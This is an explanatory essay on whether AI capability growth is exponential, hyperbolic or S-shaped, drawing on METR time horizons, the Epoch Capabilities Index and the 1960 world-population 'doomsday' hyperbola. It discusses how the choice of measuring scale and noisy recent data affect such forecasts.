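# Is AI Capability Growth Hyperbolic? Curve Fits, Their Stability and the Alternatives

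## Growth curves and the measures of AI capability

Hyperbolic growth accelerates so strongly that the quantity reaches infinity at a definite date. Some forecasters have fitted a hyperbola to the recent progress of artificial intelligence. Others fit an exponential to the same data, in which capability multiplies by the same factor every year and there is no such date, and a few expect an S-curve that levels off. These curves are close together over the few years with usable measurements, but they diverge after the last data point. Two forecasts that fit the record about equally well can differ by years on when an AI system will manage a month-long project. If one of them is hyperbolic, the gap between the capabilities they predict grows without limit as the date of infinite capability approaches.

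No real quantity becomes infinite, so the fitted law must stop holding by that date. What happens shortly before then still matters a good deal. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, observe in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that the speed of AI progress underlies large bets on infrastructure and much of the policy debate. They credit a chart of that progress from the research nonprofit METR with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown.

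### Five growth curves

Let H be the capability of the best AI system available at time t. It helps to think of H as a task length in hours, which is how METR measures capability.

Linear growth, H = a + bt, adds the same amount every month. Each doubling therefore takes twice as long as the one before.

In exponential growth, H = H0·2^(t/d), H doubles every d months. An equivalent form is H = H0·e^(rt), with a constant growth rate r = ln 2/d. The curve is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same factor.

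Growth is superexponential if its doubling time keeps shrinking, but it need not become infinite at a finite date. A double exponential, H = H0·e^(c(e^(st) − 1)), has a growth rate of cs·e^(st), which itself grows exponentially. If capability doubled every eight months now and its growth rate doubled every year, the doubling time after ten years would be about six hours. That is absurd as a forecast, but H would still be finite on every date.

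Hyperbolic growth is superexponential growth of the form

H = A/(tp − t)^q

where tp is the pole, the date at which the denominator falls to zero and H becomes infinite. Many sources call this date the singularity. The exponent q governs how early the curve starts to bend, and A sets the overall level.

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve such as H = L/(1 + e^(−r(t − tm))), with a ceiling L and a midpoint tm. Well before the midpoint it is almost exactly exponential, which makes the ceiling very hard to estimate from early data. For example, a sigmoid that starts at 1 hour and at first doubles about every eight months reaches 7.5 hours after two years if its ceiling is 100 hours, and 7.9 hours if its ceiling is 1,000 hours. An exponential with the same starting point and doubling time reaches 8 hours.

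*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page for its measurements, gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve (the most common sigmoid): small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings, and METR had seen no sign of slowing. It also reports that an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola for models released between early 2019 and March 2025. That comparison predates the steepest part of the record, so it is weaker evidence for an exponential than it might seem.

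### What follows from the hyperbola's formula

Taking logarithms of the hyperbola gives ln H = ln A − q·ln(tp − t), and differentiating gives the proportional growth rate:

(1/H)·dH/dt = q/(tp − t)

For q = 1, the growth rate is about 4% a month when 24 months remain before the pole, 8% when 12 remain, and 100% when one remains.

The doubling time D comes from asking when H will be twice its present value. That happens when (tp − t − D)^q is half of (tp − t)^q, which means that tp − t − D = (tp − t)·2^(−1/q), and so:

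D = (tp − t)(1 − 2^(−1/q))

Each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time remaining before the pole. The fraction is one half for q = 1, 29% for q = 2 and about 7% for q = 10. Infinitely many doublings fit in before the pole, for the same reason that the infinite series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... adds up to 1.

One can also describe the curve without mentioning dates. The formula for H implies that tp − t = (A/H)^(1/q). Putting this into the growth rate gives

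dH/dt = k·H^(1 + 1/q), with k = q/A^(1/q)

For an exponential, the power of H is exactly 1. Any constant power above 1 produces a pole, and the excess over 1 determines q. Growth proportional to H² gives q = 1, and growth proportional to H^1.1 gives q = 10. When the power is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with H. This is why people who take the hyperbola seriously tend to point to feedback, such as AI systems speeding up AI research.

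The power 1 + 1/q approaches 1 as q grows, so one would expect the hyperbola to turn into an exponential. It does, but only if the pole moves away at the same time. With the pole held in place, a larger q simply means faster growth. Instead, fix the present level H0 and the present growth rate r, and count time from now. The growth-rate formula then puts the pole at tp = q/r, and the hyperbola becomes

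H = H0·(1 − rt/q)^(−q)

which tends to H0·e^(rt) as q goes to infinity. This is the standard limit that defines the exponential function.

If capability is now growing at a pace equivalent to doubling every four months, the time it would take to increase fifty-fold, roughly the step from a working week to a working year, depends strongly on q.

- On an exponential it takes just under 23 months.
- On a hyperbola with q = 10 it takes about 19 months, with a pole nearly five years away.
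- On a hyperbola with q = 1 it takes less than six months, and the pole follows within days.

After four months, the exponential has multiplied H by 2, the q = 1 curve by 3.3 and the q = 10 curve by 2.05. The q = 1 curve would therefore soon be easy to tell from the exponential, but no existing measure of AI capability can resolve the 2.5% difference between the exponential and the q = 10 curve. For a while, a hyperbola with a large exponent is in practice indistinguishable from an exponential. Data that an exponential fits well are therefore also compatible with a pole, as long as the pole is far enough off.

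### A sixteen-month example

If the best system today can handle one-hour tasks and H follows a hyperbola with q = 1 and a pole 16 months away, then H = 16/(16 − t) hours. An exponential for comparison also starts at one hour and doubles every eight months.

| Month | Hyperbola (hours) | Exponential (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 8 | 3.4 |
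| 15 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 16 | no finite value | 4 |

The two curves coincide at the start and again at month 8. In between, the exponential is slightly ahead, by about 6% at month 4. A forecaster with eight months of readings could not tell which curve the data followed, and so could not foresee whether growth would run to infinity at month 16, as the hyperbola does. The hyperbola leads by a factor of 1.4 at month 12 and by a factor of more than four at month 15.

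The curves also diverge when extended backwards. Sixteen months before the start, the hyperbola is at 30 minutes and the exponential is at 15. Four years before the start, the hyperbola is at 15 minutes and the exponential is at just under one. A long record therefore distinguishes the two better than a short one, if a single growth law held throughout. That assumption is shaky for AI because the methods of building the systems changed.

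### METR's time horizon

METR defines an AI model's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as spotting which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to write custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

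The method has three steps.

1. People do the tasks against the clock. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, 2,529 hours in all, and took as the length of a task the geometric mean of the successful times. Where usable times were lacking they relied on estimates. In the current suite of 228 tasks, by Nguyen and Fithian's count, experts' values stand in for measured times on 29% of them.
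2. AI agents attempt the same tasks several times each. An agent here is a language model plus software that lets it run commands and see the results. A program scores every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human task length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve in the third step has the formula p = σ(β·(log h − log t)). Here p is the chance of success, t now means the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, β is the steepness, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With natural logarithms, the odds of success are p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. When β is 1, a task four times as long as the horizon has odds of one to four, or a 20% chance of success, and a task a quarter as long as the horizon has an 80% chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's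 model of February 2025, was very close to this case, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

This S-shaped success curve describes one model at one moment, across tasks of different lengths, and is unrelated to sigmoid growth over time. Growth over time enters only when someone plots the horizons against the models' release dates and chooses a line to fit them. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the chart's exponential look is an empirical finding rather than a product of the method. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found a doubling time of 212 days, about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. They already suspected that the trend had sped up in 2024.

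The time horizon is easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a human, and an AI agent that succeeds on such a task usually finishes several times faster. The horizon is also not the longest task a model has ever completed, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by another research organisation, loosely describes it that way before giving the method correctly. Results are mixed on tasks near the horizon. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest. The human times reflect someone closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to an employee who already knows the code. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and a score that a program can compute.

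METR has changed its task suite since Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1.0) in March 2025. For Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), in January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models on a larger set of tasks. The new values mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but individual estimates still changed. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes under TH1.0 and about 3 hours in the series that Lee (2026) published in April in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

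Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) posted a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information for a time horizon of about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. Because these figures are second-hand, the last row of the table deserves less weight than the others.

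| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Version and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | TH1.1, Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | TH1.1, Lee |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | TH1.0, Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours | TH1.1, Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) | TH1.1, Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | added May 2026 | at least 16 hours | TH1.1, METR |
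| GPT-6 Astra | update of November 2026 | about a working week (press report) | longer tasks, Faisal |

When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the TH1.1 tasks. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months. The interval around the Opus figure is wide, however, so the doubling time calculated from these two end points alone could be anywhere from 3.5 to 5.6 months.

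### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, built its index to get around a different problem. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, is informative only while models get some of it right and some of it wrong, and most benchmarks lose their usefulness within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many of them into a single scale. Epoch AI fits the formula

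performance(m, b) = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b))

to every available result of a model m on a benchmark b. C_m is the capability of the model, which becomes its ECI score, D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α_b expresses how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The fit estimates all of these numbers at once. In the 2025 edition it drew on 1,123 results, from 147 models and 39 benchmarks.

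Overlapping benchmarks place models as far apart as Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 on a common scale, which no single test could do. GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, separates weak models, with Llama 2-7B answering 17% correctly and GPT-4 92%. On a practice paper for a mathematics olympiad qualifier, GPT-4 scores only 1% and GPT-5 scores 87%. GPT-5 still scores only 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems written by mathematicians.

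| Model | Released | ECI (Epoch's 2025 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 134.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 140.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 144.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |

The best score rose by about 4 points in the first 15 months of this table and by 20 in the following 14. During the second period, in September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, according to the Epoch study *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The study found that neither model met the standard of an Epoch employee on Epoch's own work.

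A Russian news report on OpenAI's internal data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives two estimates of the recent pace. Epoch puts the rise at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using its own version of the index, puts it at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150, those rates would put the frontier at about 168 or 171 by November 2026. This extrapolation is only a rough guide, because every refit with new benchmarks can shift all the scores a little.

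An ECI point has no natural unit. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a tradeoff, since an index that isn't tied to an outside quantity such as human working time can combine many kinds of test but is harder to interpret. Past data give a rough conversion. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR had measured, each doubling of the 80% horizon went with about five ECI points. The tables above give a similar ratio for the 50% horizon, with GPT-4 and GPT-5 separated by 24 points and about five and a half doublings. At five points per doubling, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months and 16.4 points a year means one every 3.7 months, close to the 3.6 months in press reports of METR's update.

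That closeness is some evidence that the two measures track the same thing, though that thing may be narrower than "AI capability". METR's tasks are mostly software work that a program can score. The three metrics that showed acceleration in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* were also concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have focused much of their training. Epoch warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have accelerated in the same way.

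Under this conversion, a constant gain in ECI points per year is a straight line on Epoch's chart but exponential growth in hours on METR's scale, so anyone who claims that AI capability grows exponentially or hyperbolically has to specify the scale.

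## The population hyperbola of 1960

The best-known hyperbolic forecast was of world population. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), who worked in an electrical engineering department, fitted nearly two thousand years of population estimates with a curve that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The choice of a Friday the 13th suggests that they were partly joking. By coincidence, a hyperbola with q = 3 fitted to AI time horizons in 2025 had its pole within days of that date. The date has now passed, and the world population is a little over 8 billion.

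### The formula and its record

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets larger, because its members compete for food and space. This gives a logistic curve, which describes fruit flies in milk bottles quite well. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people, unlike fruit flies, can communicate and so form coalitions, until humanity as a whole is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then protect and feed its members better, so that its growth rate rises with its size.

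They assumed that the growth rate was proportional to a power of the population N, which leads to a hyperbola. To estimate its three constants they collected 24 published figures for world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to be copies of others. Least squares gave

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a margin of 5.5 years either way on the pole. The typical deviation of the data from the curve was about 7%. The three also claimed that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

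The table compares the formula with later counts. The actual figures up to 1990 come from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2025 | 96 | about 8 |

For three decades the forecast looked, if anything, too low. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the forecast in 1994, about halfway from publication to the pole.

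The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction before the total population did. In the 1960s population grew by 2.0% a year, compared with 1.6% under the formula. The two rates were nearly equal in the 1970s, and in the 1980s actual growth was 1.8% when the formula required 2.4%. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, dates the peak growth rate to 1968. Because population had risen above the curve in the 1960s, the slowdown did not bring the total below it until the 1990s. The forecast would therefore have looked successful to anyone checking only the total, long after growth had stopped following the formula.

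### How more people could mean faster growth

The 1960 paper barely explained why coalitions should speed up growth. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism. A larger population contains more potential inventors, and an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. Better technology can in turn support more people.

In his simplest model, A is the level of technology, p is population and the amount of land is fixed. Output is A·p^α, with α below 1, because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is therefore

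y = A·p^(α−1)

which falls if population grows while technology stands still.

Following Malthus, Kremer assumed that population grows when income is above some level ȳ and shrinks when it is below. It therefore settles where y = ȳ, which means that

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people. Population growth absorbs the whole gain, so income per person ends up no higher than before.

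The other half of the model describes where technology comes from. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people:

(1/A)·dA/dt = g·p

where g is research productivity per person. By the previous step, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

(1/p)·dp/dt = g·p/(1−α)

The relative growth rate of population, (dp/dt)/p, is proportional to p. Multiplying both sides by p shows that dp/dt is proportional to p². The solution is a hyperbola with q = 1, almost exactly the value von Foerster and colleagues had estimated.

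The exponent depends on the assumptions. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the growth rate is proportional to p^(2/3) when α is two-thirds, and q rises to 1.5, but there is still a pole. Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that an earlier model by the demographer Ronald Lee, with much the same feedback in a different mathematical form, gives a double exponential, which has no pole. So the general idea that people produce ideas, which in turn support more people, isn't enough to establish a pole.

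Kremer tested the relation on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Annual population growth rose by about half a percentage point for every additional billion people, starting from roughly zero. He also compared separate regions, which did not require fitting a curve through time. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. By 1500 their technological levels followed the order of their land areas, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If population had no influence on technology, the chance of that order would be 1 in 120. A comparison of five regions can't rule out every other advantage of a large landmass, but it makes the mechanism more credible than a good fit alone would.

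### The link that broke

Population stopped growing in step with technology. In Kremer's simple model, population adjusts instantly to the number the land can support, but real populations take time to grow. Once technology improves faster than population can follow, income per person starts to rise.

Rising income speeds up population growth in poor societies, as Malthus expected, but slows it in rich ones, where parents' time is more valuable and education matters more, so people have fewer children. Worldwide fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. A larger population could still produce more ideas, but the resulting wealth no longer increased the population proportionally.

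Kremer built this reversal into a fuller version of his model, in which acceleration itself eventually raises incomes enough to slow population growth, without any need for famine or a shortage of land. Von Foerster and colleagues had expected people to keep finding ways to feed themselves until they were "squeezed to death", unless society introduced a "peoplo-stat" to hold families to a little over two children. Average fertility has since fallen nearly to that level.

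Kremer's preferred regression, which gives more weight to longer periods, showed little evidence of a break at 1970, although an unweighted version did show evidence of one. He thought this slowdown was different in kind from earlier ones because rising income caused it, whereas wars and epidemics had caused the others. He based that judgement on knowledge about fertility that the population curve alone could not provide.

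### World output and random shocks

Although the hyperbola failed for population, the economy as a whole might still grow hyperbolically, because richer societies may have fewer children and still invest more in machines, education and research. Roodman therefore modelled gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His main series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars.

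Roodman added random shocks for several reasons. An epidemic that delays an invention also delays everything that would have followed from it, so the effect of a shock can grow over time. Kremer's regression gave each period a separate error and did not carry its effects into later periods. The data are also very unevenly spaced, with 5,000 years between the first two points and nine between the last two. Finally, he hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible rather than certain.

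In outline, his equation is

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

where y now stands for world output, s sets the strength of the feedback and δ allows for steady depreciation. Without the shocks, any B above zero produces a pole once growth gets going, and q is 1/B. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which corresponds to a q of about 1.8.

The shocks greatly affected when output became infinite. Among 20 simulated histories that started in 10,000 BC, one exploded by 3000 BC and others had still not done so by AD 5000. But starting from actual output in 2019, the model still put the probability that output would never explode at only about 1 in 10^69. The median date of explosion was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. These estimates assume the model has the right structure, because Roodman allowed only for random events and imprecise estimates of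 the constants.

His own checks suggest that it did. He refitted the model to the data before a given date and compared its predictions with the next observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, while all four values since 1990 were low relative to them. If the model were right, the observations should have been spread evenly across the percentiles, without such runs. The industrial revolution was more abrupt than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

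Roodman read the pole in 2047 as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could surge or collapse, with AI the most plausible cause of a new surge. He did not take the date as a literal forecast, partly because ideas need time to spread, which rules out infinitely fast growth. When he added natural resources to a related model without shocks, the same feedback produced a boom that used them up, and output crashed.

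### Poor data and separate eras

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) doubted that a single hyperbolic equation with stable constants could describe growth over ten thousand years of such varied history. In the discussion of the paper, Roodman said his favourite part was the radiocarbon studies Garfinkel had gathered, which suggest that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions.

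The early numbers are very rough. For 4000 BC, one series that Kremer reproduces gives 7 million people and another gives 86.5 million. The lower figure comes from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas much of the later work uses. In a passage that Roodman quotes, McEvedy and Jones half-jokingly admit that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

The output series also provide little independent confirmation. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces the economist Brad De Long's million-year series partly to Kremer's population data. It traces the pre-1500 estimates of Angus Maddison, another standard source, largely to McEvedy and Jones. Because the series share sources, a hyperbola that fits several of them may be fitting some of the same guesses each time.

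Kremer had a partial answer to the problem of poor data. An undercount in one period makes the growth that follows look too fast, so random errors tend to make small populations appear to grow quickly, whereas he found that larger populations grew faster. This argument does not apply to errors that the compilers share, but all the series he tried show the same pattern. Poor data weaken the estimate of any particular exponent more than they weaken the claim that growth accelerated.

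Growth can also accelerate without following a hyperbola. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes world output since two million BC as three eras of exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. In the industrial era, the doubling time was heading toward 6.3 years at the end of a long transition. This model missed the data by 1.7% on average. The best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004, missed by 10%.

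Hanson's curve could match the data more easily than a hyperbola because, by a simple count, it had eight adjustable constants rather than three. Its forecast has also done poorly. World output took from 2000 to 2019 to double, when growth should have been speeding up towards doubling every six years. Garfinkel called Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative to the hyperbola, but thought it more likely that growth within each era had been messy, with a rough limit on how fast it could go.

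Roodman accepted in the same discussion that growth might come in episodes. He objected to testing only whether the growth rate is exactly proportional to output, because any B above zero leads to a pole. He also doubted that separate eras would make the future much less extreme. Hanson calculated that if the next era brought a jump as large as the previous ones, the world economy would double about every two weeks. An endless series of ever faster eras would also reach infinity, though Hanson considered such a series unreasonable. A hyperbola implies a date for the pole based on today's growth, while an exponential era can continue at the same pace until something new replaces it.

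The long-run data do not settle this dispute, but the population forecast can be judged without them because population since 1950 is well measured. Growth slowed because rising incomes changed how many children people had. The 5.5-year margin on the pole predicted in 1960 reflected only the scatter of past figures around the curve and did not allow for a change in the underlying process. A hyperbola fitted to AI capability has the same problem. Its proposed feedback is that AI speeds up AI research, and a good fit to past models cannot show that this feedback will stay as strong until the pole.

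## How the measuring scale shapes the curve

Von Foerster and colleagues measured population by counting people, but AI capability has no such natural unit. Any growth curve for it therefore describes one particular measure, and changing the measure can turn a straight line into a hyperbola.

If the best model fails 40% of the questions on a test and the failure rate falls by two percentage points each month, the score rises in a straight line and reaches 100% after 20 months. The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, start at 1.5 and reach 4 after ten months, 9 after 15 and 49 after 19, then become infinite at month 20. The failure rate is proportional to the time remaining, and the odds plus one are its reciprocal, so they follow an exact hyperbola with q = 1 and a pole at the date when the score reaches 100%.

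METR's time horizon also re-expresses test scores, though with a much better motive.

### From raw scores to hours

METR's tasks range from about one second to at most 30 hours, with roughly even spacing on a logarithmic scale. If the spacing were perfectly even, every doubling of length would contain the same number of tasks. Consider a model that solves everything shorter than its horizon h and nothing longer. Its overall score S is then the share of the logarithmic range that lies below h:

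S = log(h/t_min)/log(t_max/t_min)

Solving for the horizon gives

h = t_min·(t_max/t_min)^S

Real models fail gradually more often as tasks get longer, rather than all at once at the horizon, but this matters little because their successes above the horizon roughly make up for their failures below it. There are nearly 17 doublings between one second and 30 hours, so each doubling of the horizon adds about six percentage points to the score. If new models gain six points every four months, the horizon doubles every four months, so linear growth in the score corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

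The late-2025 forum post *How to game the METR plot* started a long argument about this step. One commenter listed overall scores on METR's tasks of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at about three times that of o3 and twice that of GPT-5. The formula above, though a crude approximation, gives similar ratios of 2.8 and 1.8. The commenter pointed out that the same year of progress would look like an unimpressive ten points or so on a chart of raw scores.

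The post's author had recovered METR's exponential trend from the overall scores, without looking at which tasks each model solved, and suspected that it followed almost by definition from the logistic success curve. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied by fitting a different success curve, which also gave an exponential. The employee attributed the trend to the logarithmic spread of task lengths combined with raw scores that improve at a roughly constant rate. It also helps that models consistently do worse on longer tasks, so a single number can summarise their performance.

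METR chose the spread of task lengths, but not how fast scores would rise. As another commenter noted, whether one more solved task continues the trend depends on when a model solves it. If scores had not improved for a year, horizons would not have lengthened that year. The exponential is therefore a real finding, but steady progress looks exponential only because METR reports it in hours.

A hyperbolic horizon requires the raw score to accelerate, because the score must gain six points with each doubling and each doubling comes sooner than the last. The score cannot pass 100%, so any fixed set of tasks runs out before the pole. METR must then add longer tasks, and the shape of the last part of the curve depends on how well the new tasks match the old ones.

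Multiplying a task's human time by the same factor also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian recomputed the horizons of 26 models with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line (against the logarithm of time) elsewhere, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed the flat stretch in the 21 months between GPT-4, which had a horizon of 4 minutes, and o1, which had one of 40 minutes. Progress in that period was therefore smaller when measured by difficulty than by horizon, which makes the speed-up after o1 look larger. A similar flat stretch among tasks of a day or more would instead make the horizon accelerate even if progress in difficulty did not, and there are few tasks of that length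 with which to detect it.

### Three different hyperbolas

A claim of hyperbolic progress can refer to the horizon, to the logarithm of the horizon or to the ECI. These are very different forecasts. A hyperbola in the horizon is the familiar H = A/(tp − t)^q, whereas one in its logarithm is

log H = c + B/(tp − t)^q

A hyperbola in the ECI has the same form as the one in log H, with the index in place of log H. If each doubling of the horizon continues to correspond to about five ECI points, the index rises roughly linearly with log H, so a hyperbola in the ECI implies the same extreme growth in hours as a hyperbola in log H.

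Fits to log H and the ECI need the constant c because neither scale has a natural zero. Converting hours to minutes multiplies H by 60, which changes only A in a fit to H. But the conversion adds a fixed amount to log H, so without c the fit to log H would depend on the unit. The zero of the ECI is also a convention. Including c gives the forecaster one more number to adjust, which makes a good fit easier to achieve and the pole harder to locate.

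The table below starts from a 16-hour horizon that is currently doubling every four months, and places the pole of each hyperbola 24 months away. For the hyperbola in the horizon, this requires a q of about 4.2. The hyperbola in the logarithm has q = 1. Brackets show the gains in ECI points, at five points per doubling.

| Months from now | Exponential | Hyperbola in the horizon | Hyperbola in log horizon or ECI |
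|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 6 | 45 hours (+7.5) | 53 hours (+8.6) | 64 hours (+10) |
| 12 | 128 hours (+15) | 286 hours (+21) | 1,024 hours (+30) |
| 18 | 362 hours (+22.5) | 5,100 hours (+42) | 4.2 million hours (+90) |

After six months, all three forecasts lie within a factor of 1.5 of one another. After 18 months, half a year before the pole, the forecast in the last column is about 2,100 working years, while the ordinary hyperbola's is about 2.5 working years.

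On Epoch's chart, the hyperbola in the horizon bends only gently until near the end, because the index gains a fixed number of points, about 21 in this example, each time the remaining time halves. Epoch AI describes the frontier since September 2024 as linear, rising 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A linear rise in the index means exponential growth in the horizon measured in hours, so it doesn't support any of these hyperbolas.

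### Whether scores can do more than rank models

A more basic objection is that benchmark scores only put models in order. If one model scores 60% and another 40%, the first is probably better, but not necessarily 50% better. The commenter who listed the raw scores compared this to chess, where twice the Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) does not mean twice the skill, and to IQ, where a score of zero would not mean zero intelligence. The relationship between a benchmark score and anything people care about could be almost any increasing function. In some work the first success is the breakthrough and the rest hardly matter, while in other work a system is useless until it is right 99.9% of the time.

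Rescaling scores with any increasing function preserves their ranking, but it can bend a straight line upward or downward. If the data contain only a ranking, "progress is accelerating" and "progress is slowing down" are neither true nor false until someone justifies a scale.

The ECI measures the distances between models as well as ranking them, but those distances depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve. Another S-shaped curve would space the models differently. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes a chart that converts it into expected benchmark scores.

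The case for hours as a proper scale is stronger, because they have a true zero and a two-day job is twice as long as a one-day job whoever does it. In the same forum discussion, a member of the team that built METR's benchmark argued that doublings are natural steps as well. Getting groceries, for example, consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If each level of complexity combines several tasks from the level below, task length grows exponentially with the level, so steady progress through the levels produces repeated doublings.

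The commenter also objected that the best models did not seem three times more capable than a year before. The benchmark builder did not expect them to, because someone whose assistant has twice the horizon steps in half as often but has about twice as much code to understand each time, and the failures are more complicated. The builder would not have been surprised if doubling the horizon sped up long tasks by only about 1.2 times.

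This defence works for labour, but it does not make equal ratios of task length equal steps in capability. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is direct evidence that they are not. Another participant in the discussion gave the example of a calculator, for which the difficulty of long multiplication does not rise in step with the human effort it would take. Treating hours as a direct measure of capability can also give absurd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. If capability were proportional to hours, that single release would have added more capability than the whole previous history of AI.

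A hyperbola in the horizon is a meaningful claim about how long a task people could hand over, which later measurements can refute. It does not automatically hold for other work or other definitions of success, such as the human-relative horizon, which replaces the fixed 50% success rate with the reliability of people. Naam finds that the 80% horizon on real research tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

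A causal model could justify a choice of scale. In Kremer's model, it made sense to count people because each of them might invent something. Measuring the horizon in hours would be justified in the same way if the speed of AI research depended on the horizon in some simple way.

### Why the newest horizons are the least certain

Even if one accepts hours as the scale, the measurements are rough in the range where a hyperbola would be visible. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans nearly four doublings. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who stressed that METR's warnings about extreme noise were serious. Lee concluded in April 2026 that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artefact.

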